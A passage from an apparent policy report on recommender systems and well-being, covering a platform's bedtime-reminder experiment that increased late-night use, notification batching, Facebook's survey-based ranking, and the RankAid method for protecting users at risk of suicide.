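A gentler way to reduce late-night use is to remind people to go to bed. One of China's largest short-video platforms tried this from 29 April to 6 May 2022. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how 28 celebrities recorded friendly videos, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

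The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. If one of them opened the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder videos:

score = usual score + bonus

The bonus ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. The researchers analysed 100,000 people from the treatment group and 100,000 outside it. About 18% of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the others.

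The treatment group used the app 14.75% more late at night that week and 2.18% more overall. These averages include the many people who never saw a reminder. If the reminders caused the whole difference, they nearly doubled late-night use among people who saw one because of the bonus. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after it.

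Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the recommender system information about its users. Suppose a video needs a score of 0.50 to enter a woman's feed, and the bonus is 0.10.

1. Before the campaign, the system underestimates her interest in celebrities. It gives an actor's videos 0.45, so she never sees them and can't show that she would like them.
2. At 2 a.m., the bonus raises the actor's reminder to 0.55, and it appears in her feed.
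3. She likes the actor and watches to the end. The system records a finished celebrity video. It doesn't register that the actor told her to go to bed.
4. The next time the system updates, it raises its estimate of her interest. Similar videos now score 0.52 without any bonus.
5. She watches some of those too, which gives the system more evidence, and her feed becomes harder to leave.

The reminder therefore worked as a form of exploration. The system would have learned much the same from a celebrity selling shampoo.

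Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign raised late-night use, but the explanation is less certain because the researchers used changes in people's feeds to infer what the system had learned. As the explanation predicts, categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos gained a larger share of recommendations, but only very slightly. Celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% of recommended videos to about 2.06% during the campaign, and games rose from 3.92% to 4.07%. The change must have been larger among the people who saw a reminder, but it still seems small compared with the effect on their use. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, since people watched a larger share of what it recommended in almost every category.

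The videos might also have worked as advertising for celebrities, or made people fonder of the app. The ranking system didn't control live broadcasts, and the campaign had no detectable effect on how much people watched them, so a general fondness for the app probably isn't the whole explanation. Cause and effect might also run the other way. The system takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later for any reason may have received more of whatever it tends to show at night.

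Whichever explanation is right, a platform shouldn't assume that a well-meant message will reduce use. It could put reminders on a separate screen instead of in the feed, or keep people's responses to them out of the training data. It should also keep measuring use for weeks afterwards. If the Commission makes TikTok introduce breaks, it will need to check that TikTok doesn't use people's responses to them to learn what keeps each user watching.

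### Time limits, notifications and other goals for ranking

Limits that are hard to ignore have reduced use more than limits that are easy to dismiss. The tool in the "Digital Addiction" experiment cut use far more than TikTok's screen-time tool for teenagers did. The adults in the experiment may have been keener to cut down than TikTok's teenagers, but the designs also differed. People who have to wait ten minutes, or until the next day, have time to change their minds, whereas a prompt they can dismiss at once barely interrupts them. People in the experiment also moved some of the time they saved to other apps, so a limit on one product will reduce total use by less than it reduces use of that product.

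Reducing notifications seems to help most when people still get some. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people in India to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those whose notifications arrived in three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive and more in control of their phones than those who received them as usual. People who received none got few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing out. A rule that delays notifications until morning may therefore be better than one that bans them.

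Sending fewer notifications does not always reduce use in the long run. *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), by Meta's data scientists, describes a test in which Facebook sent some people far fewer of them. Visits fell at first, but over about a year they recovered, and people ended up more satisfied and using the app more. A company that judged the change after two weeks would have rejected it. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to pursue long-term value, because annoying users eventually reduced visits, but it would disappoint users who hoped that fewer notifications would help them leave.

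Companies can also rank posts by how people would answer a survey about them. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", then trained a model to predict their answers. When Facebook moved the "bad" posts down the feed, people saw fewer objectionable posts but opened the app less often. Staff then weakened the change until visits no longer fell, and Facebook released that version.

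That test shows that predictions based on surveys can change what people see, and that a company may not accept the resulting loss of engagement. Neither this test nor the Bluesky experiment, which required people to keep logging in, shows how much engagement a commercial platform would lose if it ranked everything by what people value. The loss probably depends on whether rivals have to do the same, since users who find one feed dull can switch to another.

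### Profiles that protect people

Instead of banning profiles, a platform could use them to protect people. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a method called RankAid for users at risk of suicide. It adjusts the score that an ordinary recommender system gives each item:

new score = predicted interest − α × v × risk + β × v × comfort

The user's vulnerability, v, runs from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis). The item's risk and comfort use the same 0-to-1 scale, and α and β set how strongly the system intervenes. The researchers set both to 0.2, and negative scores become zero.

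Suppose a bleak film scores 0.8 for predicted interest, 0.9 for risk and 0.1 for comfort, while a gentle comedy scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8.

| User's vulnerability | Bleak film | Gentle comedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The comedy overtakes the film once the user's vulnerability passes about 0.67. A stable user sees what she would have seen without the method.

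In a simulation using a public collection of film ratings, the method cut the harmful share of the top ten recommendations from 9.2% to zero for users with a vulnerability of 0.56 or more. At the highest vulnerability, a standard measure of how well the rankings matched people's tastes fell by nearly a third, from 0.220 to 0.150, though the researchers call this loss acceptable.

The simulation is weak evidence that the method would protect anyone. A language model judged each film's risk and comfort from details such as its title and synopsis. The researchers used those judgements both to rank the films and to decide whether the ranking was safe, so good results were likely. No real users took part, so the simulation could not test whether a gentle comedy would help them. The researchers also assumed that the system already knew how vulnerable each person was.

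Identifying the users who need protection is the hardest part. If the best model from the study of ChatGPT histories screened 1,000 similar people for depression, it would flag about 370. Roughly 125 of them would have at least moderate symptoms and about 240 would not. The model would miss about 125 others with such symptoms, who would get no protection. Offering a comedy to someone flagged by mistake does little harm, but wrongly believing that the system protects everyone could do more.

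A vulnerability score would also be useful to an unscrupulous advertiser. Changing one minus sign to a plus in the formula would push risky items towards the people least able to resist them. A platform that calculates such scores would therefore need strict rules to keep them from its advertising and growth teams, and outsiders would need a way to check that it follows those rules.

A platform could avoid using the scores by moving risky items down for everyone, or by limiting how many similar videos anyone sees in a row. That would protect people the model fails to identify, but people who enjoy bleak films would see fewer of them. It might not always work, since Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite research in which fixed penalties failed, or increased long-term harm, as users' preferences changed. Platforms could also let people say what they want to avoid. A woman recovering from an eating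 disorder could block videos about dieting without the platform having to guess why, but the block would have to last longer than signals of disinterest often do on TikTok.
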